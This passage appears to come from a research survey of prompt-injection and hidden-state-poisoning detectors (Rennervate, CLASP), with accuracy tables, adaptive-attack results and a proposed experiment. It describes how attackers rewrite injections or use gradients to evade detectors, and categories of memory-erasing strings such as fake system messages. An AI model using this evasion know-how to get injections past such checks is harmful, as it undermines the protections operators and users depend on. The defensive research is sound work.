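Zhong and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 benign examples and 100,000 injected ones. Each injection contains a simple question, such as the name of the first month, and the attack has succeeded if "January" appears in the response. The test set has 5,000 examples of each kind, from different instructions and texts than the training set. These are the results with LLaMA3-8B as the protected model:

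| Detector | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Missed injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rennervate | 99.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| TaskTracker (internal activations) | 95.1% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Attention Tracker (attention statistics) | 83.2% | 14.0% | 19.5% |
| Prompt-Guard (text classifier) | 64.4% | 69.9% | 1.2% |

Rennervate's accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 99.6% across five LLMs. The comparison with Attention Tracker and TaskTracker somewhat favours Rennervate, because Zhong and colleagues trained it on the same kinds of attack used in the test but ran the other two in their official versions.

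The detector's accuracy on new datasets was usually above 93% but varied a lot. In one combination of tasks, it missed 35.3% of injections against LLaMA3, and in another it wrongly flagged 21.5% of clean texts with Falcon-7B. An operator can't assume that the 1% to 2% false-positive rates from the main test will hold for other kinds of documents.

Zhong and colleagues also tested informed attackers. In one attack, another LLM made up to 20 attempts at rewriting each injection. This succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases without a defence. With Rennervate, it succeeded in at most 1% of cases on four of the LLMs and 19% on LLaMA3. A second attack, which used gradients from both the LLM and the detector, succeeded at most 5% of the time. These are strong results, but the gradient attack was run only on LLaMA2, where the rewriting attack had failed completely against Rennervate, and LLaMA3 would have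 been a harder test.

With Dolly-7B as the protected model, accuracy on the main test set rose from 80.9% with one response token to 93.0% with two and 96.7% with four. The first token separates jailbreaks best, but that task is different. The first word of a response can show whether the model will refuse, whereas a response to an injection may start with the same word as a normal response.

Neighbouring tokens help detection here too. Removing the averaging step lowered accuracy on all six datasets, by 0.4 to 8.9 points. Zhong and colleagues also replaced the token-level detector with a transformer that classifies the text as a whole. The transformer did better on three datasets and worse on three, but it has more than ten times as many parameters and cannot locate the injection.

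Attention weights can be hard to obtain. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) had to use a standard implementation of attention because the optimised versions don't return the weights. One of its models, a hybrid from the Qwen family, has full attention in only every fourth layer, so a detector designed for ordinary transformers has fewer layers of attention weights to use. For closed models, Zhong and colleagues suggest running the detector on a smaller open LLM, much as Tuck and Verma suggest surrogates for GPS.

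### CLASP and attacks on a model's memory

Mamba is a language model that reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, as an LSTM does. Hybrid models combine Mamba layers with attention to process long documents with less compute. Certain short strings can erase much of Mamba's memory of earlier text, and they also affect some hybrids. In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) call these strings hidden state poisoning attacks and train a detector to find them before any other model reads the document.

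CLASP runs the document through its own copy of Mamba and describes each token with 409 numbers. Of these, 45 are activations that respond more often to malicious strings. The other 364 are 14 summary statistics, such as the mean and the largest value, from each of 26 layers. XGBoost, the boosted-tree method from WDR, then labels each token using only that token's numbers. Le Mercier and colleagues left out neighbouring tokens to keep the classifier from memorising the malicious phrases, although each token's numbers still carry some information about the preceding text through Mamba's memory.

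They made three versions of each of 2,483 résumés: one unaltered, one with one or two malicious strings, and one with harmless strings of similar form in the same places. The harmless version is a valuable control because a detector can't do well just by flagging any inserted text. Most of the word-swap studies lack such a control. In the main split, all versions of a résumé stayed in the same subset.

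The table gives F1 scores for the version of CLASP that uses the 200 most informative numbers. A document counts as malicious if at least one token exceeds the document-level threshold.

| Malicious strings missing from training | Token F1 | Document F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 99.3% |
| One of the 15 (average) | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| All direct commands to forget | 78.2% | 94.3% |
| All fake system and error messages | 80.7% | 98.3% |
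| All special tokens and safety-related wording | 78.7% | 82.2% |

Document scores fall less than token scores in the first two group tests because one confidently detected token is enough to flag a résumé, even if CLASP misses the rest of the string. For the last group, both scores fall by about 17 points, and CLASP misses 17% of malicious résumés and wrongly flags about 9% of the others.

The same rule makes false alarms more likely in long documents. If 0.1% of benign tokens independently exceeded the threshold, 72% of 1,268-token résumés would contain at least one. CLASP therefore needs a much higher threshold for documents (0.98 in the main test) than for single tokens (0.36).

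The scores on unfamiliar strings are probably too high. Le Mercier and colleagues chose a new threshold for each held-out test on the test data itself, and the best token threshold fell as low as 0.06. They acknowledge that a threshold set on known strings would miss more of the new ones. The tests that hold one string out of training also include the 14 familiar strings, so failures on the new one lower the score less.

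CLASP processes 1,032 tokens per second on 32 processor cores, or a typical résumé in just over a second. Its frequent false alarms involve semicolons, dashes and the pronoun "I", so it could penalise some applicants for their writing style. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore recommend human review. They tested CLASP only on résumés, and not against attackers who know about the detector.

### The missing experiment

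Six arXiv searches found no study that trains a recurrent network or any other sequence classifier on importance scores for prompts. One could exist elsewhere, but the published detectors that come closest each lack part of the design:

- *LLMScan* (2024) measures the causal effect of each prompt token and each layer, and trains detectors on these effects. Both versions were nearly perfect on jailbreaks, but the layer effects gave better results in 39 of 52 comparisons across all its tasks.
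- *AttentionDefense* (2025) gives a random forest the attention that the model pays to its system prompt.
- *DriftNet* (2026) does use a sequence classifier, a transformer, but it reads the steps that an AI agent takes rather than scores for the words of a prompt.

A direct test of the GPS approach would need units larger than single words. A 1,268-token document split into 50-token passages would require 26 removals, close to the 20 words that GPS hides by default. Each passage could receive an importance score based on the response's probability, a surprise score, and a label for its source (system prompt, user or retrieved text). A BiLSTM would then have to outperform boosted trees and a simple running total on the same traces.

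The benign half of the data should include harmless instructions inside retrieved text, such as "preheat the oven" in a recipe. Otherwise, the detector could score well by recognising instructions in general, and it would then flag every recipe.
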